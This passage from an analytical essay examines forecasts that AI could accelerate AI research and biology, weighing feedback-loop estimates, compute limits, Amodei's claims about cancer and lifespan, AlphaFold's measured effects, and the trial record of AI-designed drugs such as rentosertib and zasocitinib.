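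The average estimate of λ, 1.40, is a possible sign of such an error. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a λ of 0.75. With that value and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 30 months instead of 17. Other errors understate the speed-up. For example, most estimates of r ignore improvements that companies make after the main training run, and counting them would raise r.

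MacAskill and Moorhouse's values of λ and β for the economy as a whole give an r of about 0.3. If AI research resembled the rest of the economy, its feedback loop would fade quickly.

### The shortage of chips

The 17-month calculation also assumes that researchers never run short of computing power for experiments. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

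Computing power is already scarce at OpenAI. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers offset about 85% of that decline by giving more chips to other models, so they evidently had many other experiments waiting for chips.

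With more efficient software, an experiment of a given size needs fewer chips, so the same supply allows more experiments. But an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so experiments may have to grow along with the models, as in Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate. Chan and colleagues conclude that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, but they add that nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow that fast. However, researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones.

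Training also takes time, three months or more for some of the largest models. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but it isn't clear how far that can go.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking could make up for a shortage of chips by making Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for experimental results. It read more widely and often predicted what an experiment would show before running it. It used chips 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain, so the result is weak evidence either way. Still, this is the right kind of experiment for estimating θ.

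### Low apples and tall trees

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR doubt a more basic assumption, that agents' work accumulates the way people's work does. In their model, which Iyer quotes in *Does AI speed up research?*, improving an algorithm is like picking apples, and an agent is a cheap robot that can reach only up to a certain height. The robot picks all the apples below that height, including some that people had missed, and then has nothing left to do.

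Suppose that an algorithm has 100 possible improvements and an agent can find 20 of them. The first few runs will find most of the 20, and the thousandth will find nothing new. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labour, but a second run did not add another week's worth.

This is a good explanation of how agent workdays can exceed human workdays while progress rises much less. It also shows a weakness in using r to forecast, because the formula treats all research labour as interchangeable. A company could have a million agents that finish all the easier research but can't do the harder research.

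But the feedback loop can continue if one generation of agents makes enough discoveries to build a generation that can make harder ones. TasteVal contains some evidence that this ability is improving. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts could still improve their result, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. Lorica also reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Iyer infers from the apple-picking model that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The autumn's results in mathematics make that too strong as a general claim, although they came in a field where a computer can check the answer.

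### What would work the same way in a laboratory

Agents that write code, analyse data and watch machines run for AI researchers could presumably do much of the same work in a biology laboratory. The skill that TasteVal measures might matter even more there, since a wasted experiment with cells or animals can take weeks. If Opus 5.5's advantage held there, 40 weeks of experiments would shrink to about 17.

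The TasteVal result probably wouldn't hold in full for biology. Scoring a result in TasteVal typically takes under ten minutes, with little noise, and a model can learn from successive experiments within a single attempt. Biological measurements are slower and noisier, and researchers often don't know in advance which measure a successful experiment should improve. Failing to repeat experiments, as Fable 5.1 did, would be a serious problem in a field where chance results are common.

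The feedback loop is specific to AI, because better AI software amounts to more AI researchers, while a new antibiotic doesn't increase the number of biologists. Biology would benefit from an r above 1 only indirectly, by getting better models sooner, and research using those models would still have to wait for measurements. Chan and colleagues likewise think that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress in general very much.

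Chips are also unusually flexible. OpenAI's researchers found new uses for most of theirs within a week, but an idle telescope can't be used for experiments on mice. The part of Cotra's estimate that best applies to a laboratory is the two- to threefold gain in software from roughly ten times the labour, because laboratories have no equivalent of extra computing power for training. A laboratory that has to wait years for a new instrument would probably gain less from the same tenfold increase in labour.

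## Could a century of biology fit into ten years?

Amodei expects powerful AI to transform biology by working as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new laboratory methods, rather than only analysing data faster. Most of his critics accept that such an AI would be useful, but they doubt that a shortage of good thinking is what slows biology.

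### The argument, step by step

Amodei, who used to measure proteins and build probes for recording from neurons, reasons as follows:

1. **A few discoveries drive most of the progress.** About one major discovery a year accounts for over half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as CRISPR, genome sequencing and optogenetics (switching on neurons with light).
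2. **Very few people make them.** Often the same researchers make several, which suggests skill rather than a random search.
3. **Many came late.** Researchers could have made them years earlier, and the successful projects were often small ones that nobody expected much from.
4. **Most don't depend on one another.** Many teams could therefore pursue them at the same time.
5. **More talent would multiply their rate by ten or more.** A hundredfold increase is much less likely, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to follow others.

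Ten times as many major discoveries could produce less than ten times as much progress. If these discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at today's pace, progress overall would be 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, just inside Amodei's range of 50 to 100, but five years would bring only about 28. To get the full factor of ten, Amodei also has to assume that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries.

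### Skill or resources?

Repeat success is weak evidence of skill, because a famous discovery attracts money, equipment and good students to the laboratory that made it. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early grant with others who had narrowly missed it. Their review scores were almost identical, but the winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years. If resources explain most repeat successes, AI would help less than Amodei expects, because it can reproduce a biologist's talent but not a well-equipped laboratory.

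His point about small projects answers this reasonably well. Katalin Karikó, whose work led to the mRNA vaccines, spent years struggling to get grants, so money can't explain that case. But people write profiles of the neglected projects that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. If only one neglected project in a hundred succeeds, either a virtual biologist has to recognise it in advance or somebody has to run all hundred.

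### Was CRISPR really 25 years late?

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a late discovery, but he starts the 25-year delay too early. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987 but had no idea what the sequences were for, and biologists in the 1980s didn't know they were part of an immune system.

According to Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked out in 2003 that the repeats belonged to an immune system. Researchers at the food company Danisco confirmed this experimentally in 2007, and in 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that one of the system's proteins could cut DNA at a chosen place. The tool therefore came nine years after Mojica's insight and five years after its confirmation. Researchers spent much of that time on experiments to find the system's parts and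 learn how they worked.

Mojica's discovery supports Amodei's argument better than the 25-year figure does. Mojica searched public databases and found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Several journals rejected his paper, which didn't appear until 2005. An AI that constantly compared all published sequences might have noticed the match as soon as the databases included the relevant viruses. In 1987, though, they held very few of them, so missing data was the limit for most of the delay.

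Hindsight also makes the opportunity look more obvious than it was. A biologist in 1990 could have listed thousands of unexplained oddities in bacterial DNA without knowing which one would lead to a Nobel Prize. AI has an advantage because it could think about all of them, although somebody would still have to test the promising ones. The possible new gene-editing mechanism that Claude found in 2026 may be an example of this advantage.

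### What biologists are short of

Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, replied to Amodei that biology mainly lacks fast experiments and good data. In his example, biologists can't reliably predict from theory whether a certain plant gene moved into the bacterium *E. coli* will produce a working protein, so they have to test it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet the functions of hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes are still unknown.

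Animals are even harder to predict. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. Other proteins can sometimes take over from a missing one, so knowing what a gene normally does isn't enough to predict what happens without it.

Many biologists hope to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace a lot of laboratory work. McCarty would love to see one, but argues that it needs measurements nobody has yet made. Most current methods give a snapshot of a cell rather than a record of how it changes. The news site Transformer describes the same problem in tumours, where measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch that cell develop resistance to a drug.

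Existing data can fill only part of the gap. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says researchers have a lot of old data but don't know how to clean it up, or whether anyone can. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, add that records of past patients' outcomes reveal correlations, but only experiments can reliably show causes. They expect that as hypotheses become easier to generate, the backlog will move "to the laboratory bench" unless someone pays for much more laboratory capacity. Their view is notable because they work at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive has predicted the end of disease.

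Amodei's list of limits includes all of these obstacles, so he and McCarty disagree mainly about how quickly a virtual biologist could overcome them. McCarty thinks researchers have to make experiments cheaper and faster before AI can reach its full potential in biology.

### How fast can the experiments go?

Inserting a piece of DNA into cells, a step in nearly all molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in under ten minutes. He thinks doubling the growth rate would save a day or two per experiment, which would make a week-long experiment at most 1.4 times as fast.

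A tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come mostly from running more experiments side by side and wasting fewer of them. This is why Amodei's argument depends so much on discoveries being independent. At one major discovery a year, a century brings a hundred. If none depended on another, a hundred teams could each spend the full ten years on one. If the longest chain of dependent discoveries had ten links, each would have to take a year or less on average. It took five years to get from the Danisco experiment to the CRISPR cutting tool, and at that pace only two links fit into a decade.

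Amodei says many, perhaps most, of the discoveries are independent, but he doesn't try to count them. His own examples are more connected than that suggests. Without cheap DNA sequencing, Mojica would have had no database to search, and CRISPR is now a standard way to improve the immune cells used in cell therapies.

Running many more experiments in parallel also takes money and manual work. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but according to McCarty it has stopped falling since 2020. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology, which requires constant small decisions based on faint signals. Sam Rodriques, who heads the AI research organisation FutureHouse, once spent six months finding out that a project in his laboratory was failing because a chemical was leaking out of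 a rubber gasket. He concluded that a robot would have to be able to notice an oily film on a dish before people could leave it to work alone.

### Do cures follow from better tools?

Biology's tools have improved enormously since the 1950s, and biologists can now read, copy and edit DNA, but new drugs have become far more expensive to develop. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, the scientist Ruxandra Teslo points to Eroom's law, the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a drug to market doubles about every nine years. Jack Scannell named it in 2012 by spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. At the rate in Eroom's law, the cost of a new drug rises about a hundredfold in six decades.

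This is the best evidence against the idea that medical progress comes mostly from a few big discoveries. It isn't conclusive, because costs also rise when regulators demand more evidence and when new drugs have to beat good existing ones. The record might also have been worse without the new tools. But a forecaster can't assume that ten times as many discoveries like CRISPR will bring ten times as many cures.

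Several people who develop drugs or study disease are sceptical. Fortune (2026) reported that David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, thinks AI is far from curing cancer. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives are bigger obstacles than a lack of intelligence. The ageing researcher Nathan Price told The Scientist that AI is rapidly improving researchers' ability to search the literature and tailor treatments, but not their ability to carry out safety trials. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, is more hopeful. He told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer by itself, but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

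Amodei answers that drugs that work extremely well need smaller trials and get approved sooner. But in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he put the typical path through regulators at seven to eight years and warned that AI would overload the system unless governments reformed it. Without reform, only drugs that entered this process in the first two or three years of the ten-year period would typically reach patients before it ended.

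### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is the best available test of what happens to biology when AI suddenly takes most of the work out of one slow step. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures, and economists have since measured the effect on later research steps.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* finds that the rate at which researchers determine protein structures experimentally has hardly changed. Researchers seem to use predicted structures to support experiments rather than replace them. Basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. The paper finds no sign so far that early drug development has shifted towards these proteins.

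According to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, only about 8% of the proteins in a major database had an experimentally solved structure before AlphaFold. Publications about the other 92% then rose by 16 to 25% relative to publications about the 8%, and by more than 35% by 2024. Because these figures are relative, part of the increase may be biologists switching from one protein to another rather than doing more research in total.

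A study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) is more favourable. It found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 were 9.3% more likely to publish research related to disease, and that papers linked to it were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Users also submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, a result that Google DeepMind (2025) highlights. That can be true while the field's total stays flat, for instance if the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods.

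The effects were modest probably because a protein's shape was just one of many things that biologists needed to know, not because the tools were hard to use. Structural biologists at first turned to computer scientists for help, but *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) finds that this tendency weakened between 2022 and 2024 and suggests that simpler tools had made the help unnecessary.

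AlphaFold's problem, predicting the structures of proteins, was also unusually well suited to AI. Transformer notes that DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a large and tidy collection of structures that biologists had already measured. The developers knew what form the answer should take, and laboratories had ways to check it. Cancer, by contrast, is more than 200 diseases, with no comparable collection of data, and a treatment could be anything from a pill to a living cell.

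Amodei could fairly object that AlphaFold is a narrow tool, while his forecast concerns an AI that does all of a biologist's work. He too would expect a small overall effect if only one step sped up. The AlphaFold record is therefore a reason for caution about forecasts based on single breakthroughs, but it is weaker evidence about virtual biologists.

### AI systems that propose hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin come closer to what Amodei has in mind. In Co-Scientist, several AI agents propose, debate and rank hypotheses. Researchers used it to look for new drug targets and new uses for existing drugs, and to study antibiotic resistance. They then tested some of its proposals in the laboratory. DeBardeleben notes that human experts chose which proposals to test.

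*Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) reports that drugs an AI system suggested for a type of leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in a dish. The system's proposed targets for liver scarring also showed promise in small lumps of lab-grown liver tissue. In a third test, it proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and hadn't yet published it. José Penadés, who led the team, said that the parts of the explanation had already been published in different papers.

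This fits Amodei's belief that connecting what biologists already know would yield important ideas. It also shows how much work remains once there is a hypothesis. Co-Scientist produced this one in days, but it took the Imperial team's experiments to establish that it was right.

Robin covered more of the research cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It searched the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste. People ran the experiments it proposed, then Robin analysed the results and chose what to test next. It eventually settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The drug improved waste clearance in cultured cells, but those experiments don't show whether it helps patients.

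All of these results are useful but ordinary in size, and none is the kind of new tool that Amodei thinks drives half of the progress in biology. They also can't be used to estimate how much AI speeds up research, because experts chose which proposals to test and nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done. A fairer test would be to give proposals from AI and from experienced biologists the same laboratory budget and count the successes.

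### Would a century of progress eliminate most cancer?

To support his cancer forecast, Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for a few decades. He infers that human scientists were already on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and that AI would just make this happen sooner.

If the cancer death rate fell by 2% a year, it would be about 87% lower after a century, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. Amodei suggests a reduction of 95% or more, which would take at least 148 years at the same pace. His figure of 2% is also high, at least for the United States, where the American Cancer Society counted a 34% fall between 1991 and 2022, or about 1.3% a year.

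| Yearly fall in the death rate | Total fall after 50 years | Total fall after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (United States, 1991 to 2022) | 48% | 73% |
| 2% (Amodei's figure) | 64% | 87% |
| 3% | 78% | 95% |

An 87% fall in the death rate would leave 13 of every hundred deaths, compared with five after a 95% fall. Amodei's range starts at 50 years of progress, so at the low end his own trend would give a fall of only 64%. To reach 95% in ten calendar years, the death rate would have to drop by 26% every year.

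Amodei also predicts that new cases will fall by 95%, but the trend in death rates doesn't support this, because death rates can fall through better treatment of the same number of cases. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, and more biologists wouldn't have made that happen ten times as fast. A 95% reduction may still be possible, but it would require advances that beat the current trend, such as the drugs Amodei hopes for that destroy tumours at their earliest stage.

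### Why 150 years is a different kind of prediction

Curing cancer completely would add only about two and a half to three years to the average American life. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, so removing it would cut the overall risk by about 20%, the same reduction as being about two and a half years younger. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) estimates a gain of about three years, using detailed American life tables.

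By the same rule, if medicine cut deaths from every cause by 95% at every age, life expectancy would rise by about 35 years, from around 80 to 115. Reaching 150 by curing disease alone would require the risk of dying to fall more than 400-fold. Slowing ageing itself would have a much larger effect. If the risk of dying doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, life expectancy would be roughly 145.

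Amodei recognises that a lifespan of 150 would require drugs against ageing, but he calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. Another gain of 35 years would bring it only to 110. He gets 150 by assuming that life expectancy will double again. He also concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing the deaths of children, which can't be repeated. In a footnote, he says that this is one place where he is willing to trust the statistical trend and ignore the biological differences.

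In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that improvements in life expectancy have slowed since 1990 across the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, Hong Kong and the United States. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100 unless someone finds a way to slow ageing markedly. Amodei predicts such a discovery, so the study undermines his appeal to the trend but doesn't show that he is wrong.

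Some biologists of ageing are more optimistic than Olshansky. In 2000, Steven Austad bet him that at least one person then alive would still be living in 2150 at the age of 150. But Austad needs only one exceptional person to reach that age, and his bet allows a century and a half for it, whereas Amodei is talking about a typical lifespan.

Amodei also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. If the best rat result carried over fully to people, an 80-year life would become a 120-year one. The turtles show that an animal can live to 200, but not that a drug could get a human to that age.

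At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that AI might help double the human lifespan in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He acknowledges in another footnote to his essay that nobody could confirm it that soon. An 80-year-old who began treatment on the first day would be only 90 at the end of the decade. Proving that a treatment extends life would mean following large numbers of people for decades, as Teslo explains in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026).

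Amodei proposes getting around this by finding reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements such as a blood test that would show within months whether a drug was working. AI could help find candidates, but to know which of them predict a longer life, researchers need records of people who have taken such drugs and lived longer, and those don't exist yet. Animals can supply some of the evidence, and those that live only a few years can supply it fastest. Kimmel sees no practical way to scale up measurements of lifespan in primates.

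## What have drugs designed with AI shown so far?

AI has shortened the search for new drugs, and one drug that computers helped to design has done very well in large trials. But by late 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that people usually describe as AI-designed. The two leading candidates are zasocitinib, for a skin disease, and rentosertib, for a lung disease. Both have gone through the same slow trials as any other drug, so they show the value of faster discovery when nothing else speeds up.

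### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease. They look for a compound that acts on it, test the compound in cells and animals, and then run three phases of trials in people. The table's trial figures come from the FDA, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The discovery time is the industry average given in *AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib.

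| Stage | What developers have to show | Number of people | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A compound acts on the target | None | 2.5 to 4 years | – |
| Laboratory and animal tests | The compound is safe enough to try in people | None | About 1 year | – |
| Phase 1 | People tolerate it, and at what dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
| Phase 2 | It seems to work | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
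| Phase 3 | It works better than the alternative and is safe in large numbers | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |
| FDA review | The evidence justifies selling it | None | 8 to 12 months | About 90% |

Multiplying the rates for the three phases gives about 6%, so roughly one in sixteen drugs that enter human trials reaches FDA review. The trade group BIO, which counted trials from 2011 to 2020, found a much higher pass rate in phase 3 (58%) but lower rates in the first two phases, with an overall approval rate of about 8%.

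The usual estimate of the cost of developing a drug is $2.6 billion per approval. This figure, from researchers at Tufts University, includes the drugs that failed and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Médecins Sans Frontières considers it absurdly high and points to non-profit developers that spent at most $186 million, including failures. Both figures appear in *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services. The review also attributes about 80% of the cost to clinical development. If so, making discovery free and instant would let the same budget pay for only 25% more drugs.

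### Which improvement would bring the most new drugs?

The FDA had approved 46 new drugs in 2026 by 9 October, according to FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). Take 50 a year as a round number, or 500 in a decade. Suppose that discovery takes three years, animal tests one, the three trial phases half a year, one and a half years and two and a half years, and review one. A new candidate then needs six and a half years to get from the end of discovery to approval. Now change one thing at a time, starting today:

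- **Discovery becomes five times as fast.** The same teams produce five times as many candidates. For the first six and a half years approvals stay at 50 a year (325 drugs), because those drugs have already left discovery. In the remaining three and a half years approvals run at 250 a year (875 drugs), which makes 1,200.
- **Half as many new candidates fail in phase 2.** The failure rate falls from two thirds to one third, so the pass rate doubles. After the same wait, approvals rise to 100 a year, and the decade brings 675.
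- **Trials take half as long.** Every drug arrives two and a quarter years sooner. The decade gains that much extra output once, for a total of about 610.

Faster discovery leads to far more approved drugs, but only if somebody runs five times as many trials. At the FDA's pass rates, 50 approvals a year require about 800 new candidates entering phase 1, and 250 require about 4,000. If there are only enough hospitals, patients and money to test 800 a year, the extra candidates have to wait for trials.

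| Change | Drugs in ten years if trials expand as needed | Drugs in ten years if no more candidates can enter trials than now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| Discovery five times as fast | 1,200 | 500 |
| Phase 2 failures halved | 675 | 675 |
| Trials half as long | 610 | 610 |
| All three | 3,200 | 900 |

Even the best case is 6.4 times the baseline, short of the tenfold speed-up in Amodei's forecast, and most of that gain depends on building trial capacity that doesn't exist. The figures in the second column are also slightly optimistic, because halving phase 2 failures sends twice as many drugs into phase 3, where the biggest trials are. On the other hand, developers with far more candidates than they can test could send only the best ones into trials. Fast discovery would then lower the failure rate, if AI can tell which candidates are best.

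A fivefold speedup is also more than AI drug companies have reported so far. Insilico Medicine says its projects take an average of 13 months to produce a drug candidate, which is 2.3 to 3.7 times as fast as the industry average it quotes.

### Rentosertib: a new target and a small trial

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Existing drugs slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it. Insilico's software picked the protein TNIK as the target, and a second program generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months.

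The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither doctors nor patients knew which treatment each patient got. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports an average gain of 98.4 ml for the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

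The difference between the groups matters more than the gain on the top dose, which made the headlines. That difference is about 119 ml, and combining the two intervals gives a range of very roughly −10 to 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. The measurement is also noisy. Two of the patients had readings that differed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of the trial, before either had taken a dose.

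The trial's safety results are less reassuring than some accounts suggest. AJMC reports serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients on the top dose, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, reports "no serious safety issues". These patients are very ill, so some of the events probably had nothing to do with the drug. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often made patients stop treatment.

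Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in phase 3 had taken rentosertib. The trial will compare the drug with placebo in about 320 patients for a year, at 47 centres in China. If the true effect is close to 119 ml, 320 patients should be more than enough to detect it, but the trial could easily miss a smaller effect. Bristol Myers Squibb recently tested another drug for the same disease, admilparant, in about 1,255 patients for a year. Johnson (2026) reports in *ALOFT-IPF* that the lower dose beat placebo but the higher dose did not reach statistical significance. It isn't clear how narrowly the higher dose missed, because the company hasn't released the numbers.

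The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for rentosertib's main results. A lead investigator thinks approval could come three to four years after the start of phase 3, if all goes well. That would be around 2030, about a decade after the search for a target began. The longest single delay so far was the 25 months between the last patient finishing phase 2a and the first one starting phase 3, which had nothing to do with chemistry or with treating patients. The whole search for the target and the molecule took less time.

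### Zasocitinib: an old target and a better molecule

Zasocitinib is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes red, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on immune signals. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug company Takeda bought it in 2022 for up to $6 billion.

In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. The trials compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) gave the detailed results in March. In June, Takeda (2026) reported a third trial, with 606 patients, which compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein.

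| Result after 16 weeks | Zasocitinib | Placebo | Apremilast | Sotyktu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71.4% | 10.7% | 32.1% | – |
| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69.2% | 12.6% | 29.7% | – |
| Completely clear skin, first trial | 33.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% | – |
| Completely clear skin, second trial | 25.2% | 1.1% | 4.3% | – |
| Completely clear skin, third trial | 35% | – | – | 14% |

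This is much stronger evidence than there is for rentosertib. The trials were large, their results agree, and zasocitinib beat two pills that doctors already prescribe. But it caused more side effects than placebo. In the first two trials, 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib had a serious adverse event within 16 weeks, compared with under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast.

The FDA is now reviewing the drug and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus began work on TYK2 around 2016 and identified the compound in 2020. If the FDA approves it on time, development will have taken about eleven years, roughly as long as for an ordinary drug.

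### How much of the design was AI?

Reuters called zasocitinib "AI-crafted" in *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (Ananthan, 2025). Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* also presents an interview with a Takeda vice president about the drug's design as a story about AI. But Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" (quoted in AIAIAI.FYI).

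Nimbus and its partner Schrödinger relied heavily on free energy perturbation, a method that uses physics to calculate how a small change to a molecule would affect how tightly it binds to a protein. They combined it with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Chemists have used such simulations for decades, and whether they count as AI depends on the definition. Nimbus also didn't have to find a target, because Bristol Myers Squibb was already developing a drug against TYK2. According to a commentary quoted by IntuitionLabs, Nimbus "built a better molecule against a known, clinically validated target".

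Rentosertib has a better claim to the label, since Insilico says that AI chose its target, TNIK, as well as the molecule. But cancer researchers had already studied TNIK for years, and Insilico notes that others had linked it to several signalling pathways, including TGF-β, one of the best-known drivers of scarring, or fibrosis. An expert might have connected TNIK to fibrosis without AI, although the investigators say that nobody had done so before.

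The distinction between improving a molecule and choosing its target matters for forecasts because most failures come in phase 2, when developers find out whether hitting the target helps patients. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can improve a molecule once somebody knows what it should do. Only drugs whose targets AI chose, such as rentosertib, can show whether AI is good at choosing targets, and rentosertib's first real test of this ends in 2029.

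Both drugs also predate the current AI models. A company that started a project with the best models of 2026 and matched rentosertib's pace would still be looking for a candidate in 2027. Today's results, whether disappointing or good, are therefore weak evidence of what powerful AI could design.

### Has the FDA approved one yet?

Neither drug is on the FDA's list of new approvals, which runs to 9 October 2026. A review by IntuitionLabs found no approved AI-designed drug by mid-October, and AIAIAI.FYI, which relies on that review, still listed none on 18 November. Zasocitinib will probably be the first to be approved.

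The answer depends on how "designed with AI" is defined, though. On 23 September the FDA approved lirafugratinib for bile duct cancer. Relay Therapeutics designed it with the help of long computer simulations of how the target protein moves. If zasocitinib counts as AI-designed because of the simulations used to design it, it is hard to see why lirafugratinib doesn't. By a still looser standard, the first success came in 2022, when the FDA approved the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. BenevolentAI had used AI to help propose that use in February 2020, but chemists had designed the drug years earlier without AI.

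### Do AI-designed drugs fail less often?

The figures people usually quote come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 counted how many AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in trials up to the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 out of 24 (88%) had succeeded, compared with an industry average of 40 to 65%. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

Four successes out of ten drugs is too small a sample to pin down the true success rate, which could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result is more certain, but AI may not be the reason for it, since a company that picks well-understood targets or licenses a compound with a known record would also do well in phase 1. Raising the phase 1 pass rate from the FDA's figure of 70% to 88% would produce only about a quarter more approved drugs, if pass rates in the later phases stayed the same.

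The evidence had changed little by July 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, writes that these drugs tend to do better in phase 1 but that the advantage may not last. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which aimed at a target found with AI, didn't get past an early trial. Market researchers have published more optimistic numbers. For example, IntuitionLabs cites a BCC Research report that puts approval rates for "AI-validated targets" at about 20%, up from 10 to 15%. It is hard to see how anyone could have measured that, since there are no agreed approvals to count.

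Individual phase 3 trials now provide better evidence. Zasocitinib has succeeded in phase 3. Results for GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI, should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029, and results for rentosertib later in 2029. Three drugs won't give a reliable success rate either, but a clear phase 3 success for rentosertib would be stronger evidence than another dozen good phase 1 results.

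### Are trials slow because most drugs barely work?

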